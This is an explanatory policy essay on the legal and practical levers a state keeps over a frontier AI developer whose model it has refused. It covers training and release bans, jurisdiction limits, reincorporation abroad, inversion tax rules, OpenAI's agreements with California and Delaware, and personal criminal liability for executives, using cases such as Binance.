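# State leverage over AI developers beyond market access

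## What can a state still do to a developer whose model it has refused?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that there are five to ten in the United States, and most of the rest work in China. Governments have started to claim a say over what these companies release. Where the law allows it, an official may refuse a model, which means forbidding its release or any further training.

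When a state refuses a model, the usual sanction is loss of market access, the permission to offer a product to users in that country. The developer still has its engineers, its money and its model weights, the file of numbers needed to run the trained model, and may decide to continue elsewhere. Whether it can depends on the government's other levers, which are any legal or practical powers, apart from closing the market, that can make a developer obey. The home state, where the developer has its legal seat and main offices, usually has the most levers. A host state is any other country where the developer has offices, data centers or a new legal seat.

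A developer with its legal seat in Delaware and offices in San Francisco has several options if a US regulator refuses its model. It can shelve the model, or stay where it is and sell only to customers in places like London or Singapore, using servers outside the US. It can also send the weights to a foreign data center and continue training there, or try to move the whole company, starting with its legal seat (redomiciliation).

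### Refusing release and refusing training

A ban on domestic sales does little against most of these plans. Training requires chips, electricity, data and skilled people, but not customers, so the developer can keep training the refused model and its successor in the same building. It can also use the model internally to write code and run experiments.

The ban also does not stop the developer from releasing the model elsewhere. The developer can serve customers in one country from servers in another, and if it publishes the weights anywhere, people in the home state can download them too, so the domestic ban will also have largely failed. The developer does lose its home revenue, which over a year or two might leave it short of money for the next training run, but that is a slow way to stop a particular model.

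Refusing permission to train addresses the danger closer to its source than refusing permission to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a model develops dangerous properties, it will probably do so during training, before anyone has asked for permission to sell it. But a training ban is harder to enforce. Training involves no public launch, so the regulator has to know what is running in the data centers, and a developer that cannot train in one country has a reason to train in another.

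### Approval law in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). China has required developers of many public-facing generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator since August 2023.

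The United States has no law in force that requires government approval before an AI model is released. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The review is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it in September.

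On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export control powers, which normally govern goods and technology leaving the country. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export control authorities of this kind.

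Officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. It also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, but that this order had not followed one. After the restrictions ended on 30 June, Fable 5 went back on general sale, while Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations the government had approved, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

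This is the closest the United States has come to refusing a model, and the refusal applied only to release. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and the order, as Anthropic described it, did not require the company to stop training. OpenAI accepted a similar limit without a public order, restricting its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a group of government-approved customers at the administration's request. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now choosing which organisations got new models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not give approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, because officials were exercising much of the influence of a licensing office without a licensing law. A developer that wanted to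 test their authority therefore had no statute on model approval to challenge in court.

Several bills would supply one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.
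- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre set bounds on how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them.

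That last power comes closest to refusing permission to train a model. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

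A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or slow a model, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). At the maximum, a year of fines would total $7.3 billion, which would hurt any company with assets the government can collect from.

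Congress has passed none of these. The newest development, announced by the White House on 3 December, is also voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but there is no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

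### Where a state's authority ends

Even a well-drafted approval law runs into borders. International lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three kinds, which stop at different places.

- **Making rules.** Congress could forbid any US company to train an unapproved model in any country.
- **Trying cases.** A federal court in California could hear a claim against a developer that has moved its seat to Singapore but keeps an office in San Francisco.
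- **Enforcing.** US marshals can seize servers in Virginia, but they cannot do so in Abu Dhabi unless the authorities there agree.

A state needs some link to the conduct it regulates. The most obvious is territory. A training run in a Texas data center comes under US law whoever owns the company. Nationality is another link, so a Delaware company or an American engineer can remain bound by US law while working in Dubai. A state may also claim authority over conduct abroad that has effects at home. The EU can regulate a model on that basis if a developer trains it in California and offers it to users in France.

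None of these grounds lets a state send its police across a border. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. So a government can lawfully forbid a training run abroad but have no direct means of stopping it. It has to ask the host state for help or put pressure on the developer through whatever the developer still has in the government's own territory.

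A state's power over a developer on its own territory is often enough to cut off a model worldwide. The June order went to one company in San Francisco, and customers all over the world lost the two models that evening, without any foreign court or police force having to act. Other governments noticed, and Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

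### Evasion and the regulator's reply

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that finds the rules too costly may then leave the market, as Google and Meta left China over its censorship laws.

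Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would leave them worse off than compliance, or when they expect the regulator to respond with harsher measures. Regulators tend to tolerate evasion when they lack technical skill or political will, particularly if enforcement requires another country's help.

Countries also compete for AI companies. *AI regulation* (2025) argues that governments and companies have to trade off the risk of arbitrage, where firms shop for the laxest rules, against the risk of a world split into incompatible regimes. In a ProMarket version of the argument, the three authors read Trump's executive order of January 2025, which dropped several Biden-era safety rules, as a possible invitation to move operations to the United States. Seventeen months later the same administration ordered two models withdrawn from foreign users, so a developer that moves in search of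 lax rules has no assurance that they will last.

This model of state leverage works well for states that are mainly markets. It fits a company's home state less well because it treats withdrawal from the market as the company's last move. Google's headquarters and most of its engineers were never in China, so Beijing had little leverage over it after it withdrew. A US developer that gives up its US customers still has nearly everything else in the United States.

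A state that has refused a developer's model may still be able to act on the developer's parent company, staff, compute, weights or outside capital. The parent company has a legal seat and directors, and some of the staff are foreigners on visas. Most developers rent most of their compute, the specialised chips and time on them needed to train and run models, from bigger firms. Few could pay for their next model without outside capital. These things differ enormously in how easily they move. Someone can copy the weights to another continent in hours, while a data center stays where it is.

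The June case involved more than one of these forms of leverage. Foreign staff lost access to the models, and the report that set off the order came from security researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. A supplier can evidently be a source of information for the government as well as a service the government can have cut off.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most of the debate over approval has been about models. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, propose that the law cover the large companies that develop them. The rules would apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a set amount. Financial and insurance regulators already regulate at the company level, since products in those industries also change faster than rules can.

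Their case rests on the claim that a model-based trigger becomes outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gains much of its ability from extra computing while it works on an answer. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. It is also unclear what to count, such as whether a failed run that engineers restart from a checkpoint counts twice. Regulators could settle such questions, but they would have to keep doing so, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

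Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to place legal duties on the company matters a good deal after a refusal, although they were not writing about developers that flee. If the only legal duty is to get approval before release, a developer that gives up the release has no further obligations, even if it keeps training models. A duty on the company continues as long as the company keeps spending. Such duties might include protecting algorithmic secrets and watching for sabotage by insiders, neither of which depends on a launch. A home state can also apply them to the company's foreign data centers, based on the company's nationality, and it would learn from reports and audits about a training run it might want to stop.

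The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, kept a threshold of 10^26 operations and added tests of company size. It defined a "large frontier developer" as one that, with its affiliates, had taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. Such a developer would have had to publish a plan covering its decisions on internal use and release, and the security of its weights against unauthorised transfer. California and New York already use company revenue to define the same term, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

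Counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to escape its duties by splitting up. But the July text defined a frontier developer as an entity that had trained a frontier model or begun to, so it arguably did not cover an unrelated foreign buyer that acquired finished weights and only ran them. A duty is also hard to enforce once the company has no people, property or suppliers within the state's enforcement jurisdiction, meaning the state's power to carry out orders by arrest, seizure or closure.

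### Two tests for each lever

A state's options differ first in whether they can stop release, training or the company itself. A ban on domestic sales stops release in one country. The June order stopped release everywhere but did not restrict training. To halt training, a state has to act against the computing or the people who run it. To halt the company, it has to act against the company's legal existence or its money.

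The state's leverage also depends on how much time, money and legal risk it would take for the developer to move out of reach. These depend on when it moves. A developer that leaves before any refusal may need only the ordinary permissions, but one that sends its model weights abroad a week after a refusal may be violating the order, as may the people who arrange the transfer. The delay can matter more than the expense, because competitors keep working. If the developer needs two years to resume training abroad, it may keep its model out of the regulator's hands but no longer have one that anyone wants to buy.

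## Can a developer change its legal home?

A developer can sometimes change its legal home within weeks, much faster than it can move a data center. It gains less from the change than one might expect, because most of a government's power over a company comes from having the company's people and property within reach.

### What incorporation gives a state

In the United States, companies usually register with one of the fifty states, and large ones mostly choose Delaware, wherever they operate. A company that chooses Delaware files a charter there, which sets out its purpose, its classes of shares and who may elect its directors. Delaware law then governs dealings among its directors, officers and shareholders, even if all of them live in California. This rule is called the internal affairs doctrine.

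Delaware's Court of Chancery, a business court without juries, supervises the directors of Delaware corporations. Anyone who becomes a director accepts the court's jurisdiction over their conduct in that role, wherever they live. Its judges have held that directors who knowingly lead a company to break the law are disloyal to it, even if the company profits. But shareholders normally bring such cases, so a government that had refused a model might have to wait for an investor to sue.

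Delaware can also end the company by revoking its charter. Section 284 of the state's General Corporation Law lets the attorney general ask the court to do this for abuse or misuse of corporate powers. The court can then appoint a receiver to take over the company's property and wind up its affairs. Attorneys general rarely try to revoke the charter of a working business. In China, the market regulator can revoke a company's business licence without going to court, and the company must then dissolve.

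If the aim is to stop a model, appointing a receiver matters more than dissolving the developer. Dissolution does not delete the weights, and the engineers can immediately join another firm. A receiver would control the weights, passwords and cloud contracts, and could shut down a training run. But a foreign court might not recognise the receiver's authority, so a copy held by a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi could remain outside the receiver's control.

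All of these powers belong to Delaware. If the US Commerce Department refused a model, it would have no authority over the developer's charter, and Delaware's attorney general, an elected state official, would not have to help.

### The "corporate death penalty"

A bill now before Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would give the federal government a power of this kind. Any entity that violates the bill's bans, or tries to get round them, would face "the corporate death penalty". The trade publication MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The sponsors' one-page summary does not specify who would bring the action or what would happen to the company's model weights.

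The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Once the pause ended, the department would grant charters, and only companies holding one could develop or sell advanced AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The charter may be the more useful power, since the agency that refused a model would also control the developer's permission to operate. National banks similarly hold federal charters, and if a court convicts one of money laundering, the regulator must hold a hearing on whether to revoke its charter.

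Existing criminal law has a narrower version of this. Under federal sentencing guidelines, judges should fine an organisation all of its net assets if it operated mainly for a criminal purpose. A developer with hundreds of millions of lawful users would hardly fit that description.

The Sanders bill would apply to far more companies. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the bill's sponsors have said current models have. Reason is a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, but its reading seems right. If so, the leading developers would violate the law as soon as it took effect.

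It's hard to imagine a government dissolving all of the developers. Dissolution would work mainly as a threat, and would be nearly impossible to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002, and there was no business left to revive when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

The bill is not law. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it.

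### How a Delaware corporation would leave

Suppose a Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco wants to become a Singapore company. Its board adopts a plan and puts it to the shareholders. Delaware used to require the approval of every share for a conversion, but since 2022 it has required only a majority of the voting shares. Big investors often have contractual vetoes too. A private company can collect the votes in writing within days, while a listed one must send shareholders a long disclosure document and hold a meeting.

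The company can then convert directly into a Singapore company and remain the same legal person. Singapore has allowed foreign companies to do this since 2017. The company keeps its old debts, and people with claims from its time as a Delaware company can still sue it in Delaware.

More often, large companies have used a merger to put themselves under a foreign parent. For a Singapore parent, for example, the organisers set up a company there, which creates a temporary Delaware subsidiary. The subsidiary merges into the developer, and the developer's shareholders receive shares in the Singapore parent. The developer then has a foreign owner, but it is still a Delaware corporation with the same contracts, leases and staff, and Delaware's court and attorney general have the same powers over it as before.

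#### Tax on the way out

Congress passed section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code in 2004 to discourage such moves, known as inversions. It generally applies when a foreign company takes over a US company and the US company's former shareholders end up with at least 60% of the new parent. If they have 80% or more, US tax law treats the parent as an American company. Between 60% and 80%, the parent counts as foreign, but for ten years the US company cannot use losses or credits to reduce its tax on gains from transferring or licensing property to the foreign group. For an AI developer, that property would include its model weights.

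OpenAI was worth roughly $500 billion in October 2025, when Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune. If a developer of that value combined with a foreign partner under a new foreign parent, and each company's shareholders received shares in proportion to their company's value, the developer's shareholders would own 500/(500 + F) of the parent, where F is the partner's value in billions of dollars.

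| Value of foreign partner | Share held by the developer's former shareholders | US tax treatment of the new parent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 91% | American company |
| $200 billion | 71% | Foreign company, with ten years of limits on tax relief |
| $400 billion | 56% | Foreign company, outside section 7874 |

To get its old shareholders' stake in the new parent below 80%, the developer needs a partner worth more than $125 billion, and to get it below 60%, one worth more than $333 billion. Few companies outside the United States are that large. A sovereign wealth fund cannot get the stake below 80% by putting $130 billion of cash into the new parent, because Treasury rules generally ignore shares issued for cash as part of the deal. Simply converting to a Singapore company without a partner leaves the old shareholders with 100%.

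An exception applies to groups with substantial business in the new country. Under the Treasury's test, the group must have at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets and income there. A developer that met this test would already have moved much of its business.

The tax does not prohibit a move. A company that US law still treats as American pays about what it would have paid anyway, and a developer that is losing money may pay little at first. But if the tax code accepts the parent as foreign, American shareholders who swap their shares may owe capital gains tax immediately, without having received any cash to pay it. Founders and early employees would have the largest gains because their shares cost them almost nothing, and the company needs many of their votes to approve the move.

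The government can also change how ownership is calculated at short notice. In 2016 Pfizer planned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, a drug company with its legal seat in Ireland, and expected its own shareholders to own 56% of the combined company. Without a vote in Congress, the Treasury issued new rules that excluded some of Allergan's shares from the calculation, which raised the Pfizer shareholders' stake above 60%. Pfizer dropped the deal two days later.

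#### Review of foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It has 45 days for a first review and 45 more for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal, and courts cannot review the president's findings.

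A Singapore parent company still owned mostly by Americans may not count as a foreign buyer. But a foreign partner large enough to get the developer past the tax thresholds will probably want board seats and access to the technology, and those rights bring a deal before the committee. A developer that moves without such a partner could therefore avoid the review but would remain a US taxpayer. Bringing one in would give the president a chance to stop the deal.

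### What a new registration leaves in place

If a San Francisco developer reincorporated in Singapore but kept its managers in San Francisco, California courts could still hear almost any claim against it. The US Supreme Court treats a company as at home both where it is incorporated and where its top managers direct its business. The developer's American data centers would also stay under US law.

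For decades, Chinese companies have had legal seats abroad while remaining subject to Chinese regulators. The parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent, which both develop large AI models, are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but Chinese regulators still fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2021. Chinese authorities can also review companies that relocate more than their legal seat. Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore and still came under review in Beijing.

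Moving its legal home from Delaware to Singapore would give a developer some protection from US leverage. A US court cannot dissolve a Singapore company, though it can appoint a receiver for the company's American property. The United States would also lose nationality as a ground for regulating what the company does abroad, but that loss matters little until the developer has a data center and engineers in another country. Even then, US law would still bind American engineers abroad, and some US rules apply to the technology regardless of who owns it. Singapore would also acquire the charter powers that Delaware gives up, so the developer would still be subject to this kind of leverage.

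The United States demanded that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, become a US company, so registration has some value to governments. But the demand had force because the case also involved access to American chips.

A developer may find it harder to move its legal home after a refusal. A court can freeze the developer's property if it thinks the property is being moved to defeat an order, and directors who approve the move may have to defend their decision in the Court of Chancery. Moving before any refusal is legally safer, but shareholders then have to accept the tax and disruption to prepare for a refusal that may never happen.

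### Moving between US states

Within the United States, the paperwork for changing a company's legal home is quick. In January 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. About two weeks later, SpaceX, his private rocket company, moved its registration from Delaware to Texas. Tesla, a listed company, needed a shareholder vote and completed the same move in June. Neither company needed a foreign partner or faced an inversion tax.

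Moving a developer's legal home to another state changes which state's courts and attorney general supervise the company. It has almost no effect on a federal refusal, because Congress, the Commerce Department and the federal courts have the same authority over a Texas company as over a Delaware one.

Moving a headquarters, unlike moving a registration, means relocating managers and eventually staff. OpenAI reportedly considered moving its headquarters when it faced opposition from California.

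### OpenAI and California

OpenAI is a Delaware company that works mainly in San Francisco. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. By 2024 it wanted to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary shares, and it at first planned to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California opened reviews. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to California that May, OpenAI disclosed that its recent investments depended on restructuring in the near term and promised that the nonprofit would stay in control.

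#### Why a charity is harder to move

The attorneys general had this influence because OpenAI's parent is a charity. An ordinary company's shareholders can sell, move or close it if enough of them agree, but a charity has no owners. Its directors hold its property for a stated purpose, and an attorney general can go to court if they use it for something else. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

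California's authority extends to nonprofits registered in other states, because its charity law covers those that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI was replying to a petition that argued over which state's law should apply, and it chose not to contest that point while it was cooperating with both offices.

Charity law also makes leaving expensive. Experts cited by Fortune (2024) said that if OpenAI's nonprofit lost control of its subsidiaries, OpenAI might have to pay the nonprofit for the interests and assets it gave up. OpenAI said those assets were mainly the nonprofit's stakes in the for-profit business. A sale to a friendly foreign buyer at a low price would therefore give an attorney general grounds to sue, even if every investor had agreed.

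#### The reported exit

On 8 September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if political opposition there threatened the company's restructuring, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan* (2025). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Executives have Discussed Moving Out of California as Political Pushback Grows* reports that about $19 billion of investors' money was at stake.

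OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave". Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) treated this as a denial, but OpenAI's reply left open whether executives had discussed leaving.

Leaving California probably would not have solved OpenAI's problem. California could have argued that the charity had built up its assets there over ten years, and Delaware's review would have continued wherever OpenAI had its offices. Leaving was more plausible as a threat, since California stood to lose thousands of jobs and a good deal of tax revenue.

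#### The agreements of October 2025

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who settled with OpenAI on 27 October, told Fortune that the state had secured a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California". The commitment in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is weaker. OpenAI agrees to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new for-profit company in California, subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If California blocked a model that the directors thought humanity needed, they could argue that the mission required OpenAI to leave.

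The nonprofit must notify the attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to moving either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement contains no explicit power to veto the move, but the attorney general has reserved all legal rights, so the state could use the 21 days to prepare a lawsuit.

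Both sides also accept the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes over the agreement, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. If OpenAI moved to Texas, California could still sue it in San Francisco.

The agreement also covers the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the for-profit company's. The attorney general receives notice of material changes to the committee's authority but cannot order the committee to act, so the decision to halt a release stays inside OpenAI.

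The text does not forbid OpenAI from opening laboratories abroad, training models there or storing weights in foreign data centers. A new state of registration requires notice only if it comes with a change to the company's mission, its control or the nonprofit's special shares. A sale of material assets needs the nonprofit's approval, not the state's. OpenAI could therefore move much of its work overseas and still keep its promise about headquarters.

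Delaware announced on 28 October that it did not object to OpenAI's restructuring. The commitments its Department of Justice listed include the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors and advance notice of significant governance changes, but not a headquarters condition. To leave the authority of both attorneys general, OpenAI would have to move its charter out of Delaware and its business and charitable assets out of California, and either attorney general could go to court before the move was complete.

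#### Other developers

No charity controls OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against the interests of shareholders and of others the company affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board, which would give them a say in any move. But Delaware generally lets only shareholders with about 2% of the stock, or less in a listed company, sue to enforce the balancing duty, and no attorney general enforces it on humanity's behalf. In May 2025, OpenAI described xAI as a Nevada corporation with headquarters in Texas. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, where Musk's voting control makes a shareholder vote on moving much easier to win. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a British operating company, but belongs to Alphabet, a Delaware corporation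 run from California. Alphabet could change the laboratory's legal home without changing its own, but the United States would still have authority over Alphabet.

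## Can executives and staff be held personally?

A developer that moves its legal seat to Singapore may still have a chief executive with a US passport and a house in California. A government can punish such a person for what the company does, forbid them to work for it, or stop them from leaving the country. Democracies punish executives fairly often and forbid work in a few narrow fields, but they rarely stop a citizen who faces no charge from leaving.

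### When officers answer for a company's offence

An American executive is normally guilty of a crime at their company only if they took part in it, for example by ordering it or helping to hide it. If a developer kept training a refused model, prosecutors would need messages or witnesses to show that the chief executive knew.

For some offences, US courts drop that requirement. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a prosecutor need only show that an officer had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. In the leading case, prosecutors charged John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had left the problem to capable subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975, and he paid a $250 fine. Later penalties have been harsher. In 2015, a judge sentenced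 two egg producers to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

Courts apply the responsible corporate officer doctrine mainly to laws on food, drugs and pollution. They would be unlikely to extend it to AI without a statute, but Congress could write one. Officers have a defense if they were powerless to prevent the violation, but a chief executive who can order a training run stopped would struggle to show that.

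Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, when Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company then fails to comply, the manager also commits an offence unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Officers can also be prosecuted if the company disobeys certain child safety orders with their consent or through their neglect.

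The British Act does not require approval for AI models, but a similar rule would help a regulator find out whether a developer is still training a model that was refused approval. A named manager who could go to prison for a false answer has a personal reason to tell the truth, which a fine paid by the company would not give them.

### Prison terms in the AI bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the harshest personal penalties of the current US proposals. Anyone who violates or tries to evade its bans and pauses could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti reported that the maximum would apply "in some cases".

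According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. An executive could face prosecution for continuing a training run after staff warned that the model might develop a banned trait. The bans also cover possession and funding, so an engineer holding a copy of the weights or an investor paying for the work could be liable too.

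The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so nobody could go to prison for having trained a model before the ban. Keeping the model afterwards could still be an offence. The ban on circumvention might also apply to an executive in San Francisco who arranged for a paused training run to continue in Abu Dhabi.

Other bills rely more on financial penalties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaching an order would have cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful breaches would have been crimes, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The developer could have asked for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have had to justify the order.

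According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to third parties for harm from a model's unintended actions. That liability would fall on the company. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department evaluation before deployment. Developers that did not comply would face fines starting at $1 million a day.

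The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already makes willful breaches of US export controls a crime. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, as Futurism reported. Hawley also proposed a ban on AI exports to China in 2025, and his bill borrowed these penalties. When the Commerce Department used export control powers against Anthropic's models in June, executives who knowingly ignored the order would have risked prosecution under the 2018 act. The Sanders bill would add prison terms for building a model in the United States, which export law does not punish.

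All of these bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027. According to Reason, Representative Casar has said the next Congress should prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Casar thinks it might win some Republican support. It is unclear whether a narrower bill would keep the 20-year sentence.

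### Nationality, travel and extradition

US law can apply to American citizens abroad if Congress makes that clear, so an American founder who continues a forbidden project in Dubai could face charges in California. Prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed until the founder travels to a country that will make the arrest. Even without an arrest, staying away is hard for a founder with family in the United States, or with investors and suppliers in allied countries.

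A government usually needs extradition to bring someone back against their will, which means another state arrests the person and hands them over for trial. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, but not with China, Russia or the United Arab Emirates. Many countries also refuse to hand over their own citizens. France, for example, does not extradite French citizens to the United States.

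Most treaties also require dual criminality, which means the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Releasing a model without US approval would probably not be a crime in a country with no approval law. But judges look at the conduct and not just the name of the offence, so prosecutors may be able to describe it as a more familiar offence.

Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at Vancouver airport in December 2018 at the request of the United States. US prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaking US sanctions. Her lawyers argued that her conduct was not a crime in Canada, which had no equivalent sanctions. A Canadian judge disagreed in 2020, because lying to a bank in a way that puts it at risk is fraud in both countries. Meng spent nearly three years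 on bail in Vancouver before US prosecutors agreed to defer the case and let her go home.

Prosecutors have few grounds to charge an AI executive who openly resigns, flies to Singapore and trains a new model. But an executive who falsely tells the regulator that training has stopped, or misleads a cloud provider about who is renting its chips, may commit an offence that a Singapore court would recognise. Hiding a move is therefore personally riskier than announcing it, although an announcement gives the government time to respond.

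A host state can sometimes bypass extradition by cancelling a foreigner's residence permit and deporting them. It can also protect a founder it wants to keep. For an executive choosing a new country, how its government will behave under American pressure may matter more than the wording of a treaty.

### Changpeng Zhao and Binance

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, was hard to locate in any one country. Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian citizen born in China, launched it in Shanghai in 2017. It moved to Japan within months, then announced a move to Malta, and for years said it had no headquarters. Zhao settled in the UAE, which had no extradition treaty with the United States.

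Zhao nevertheless flew to Seattle in November 2023 and pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. Binance pleaded guilty too and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Zhao resigned as chief executive and paid a $50 million fine. A judge refused to let him return to the UAE before sentencing. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but in April 2024 he received four months, and he left custody that September. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

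The US case against Zhao depended almost entirely on Binance serving American customers. Binance had to register with the Treasury and check for money laundering because it did business in the United States. It had said publicly that it was blocking American users, while its staff helped some of the largest ones stay. If Binance had kept Americans out from the start, prosecutors would have had no comparable charge against Zhao.

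A foreign AI developer could avoid this kind of liability by properly blocking American users. Blocking them would protect a developer leaving the United States less, because its executives will already have trained the model, signed contracts and probably made statements to regulators there.

Zhao, Binance's founder, came to the United States voluntarily. The settlement let Binance continue trading, whereas fighting the charges would have left the company facing prosecution and Zhao unable to travel safely to much of the world. But his pardon shows how much personal penalties depend on who holds office, and a founder who expects a friendlier president might wait abroad.

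### Pavel Durov and Telegram

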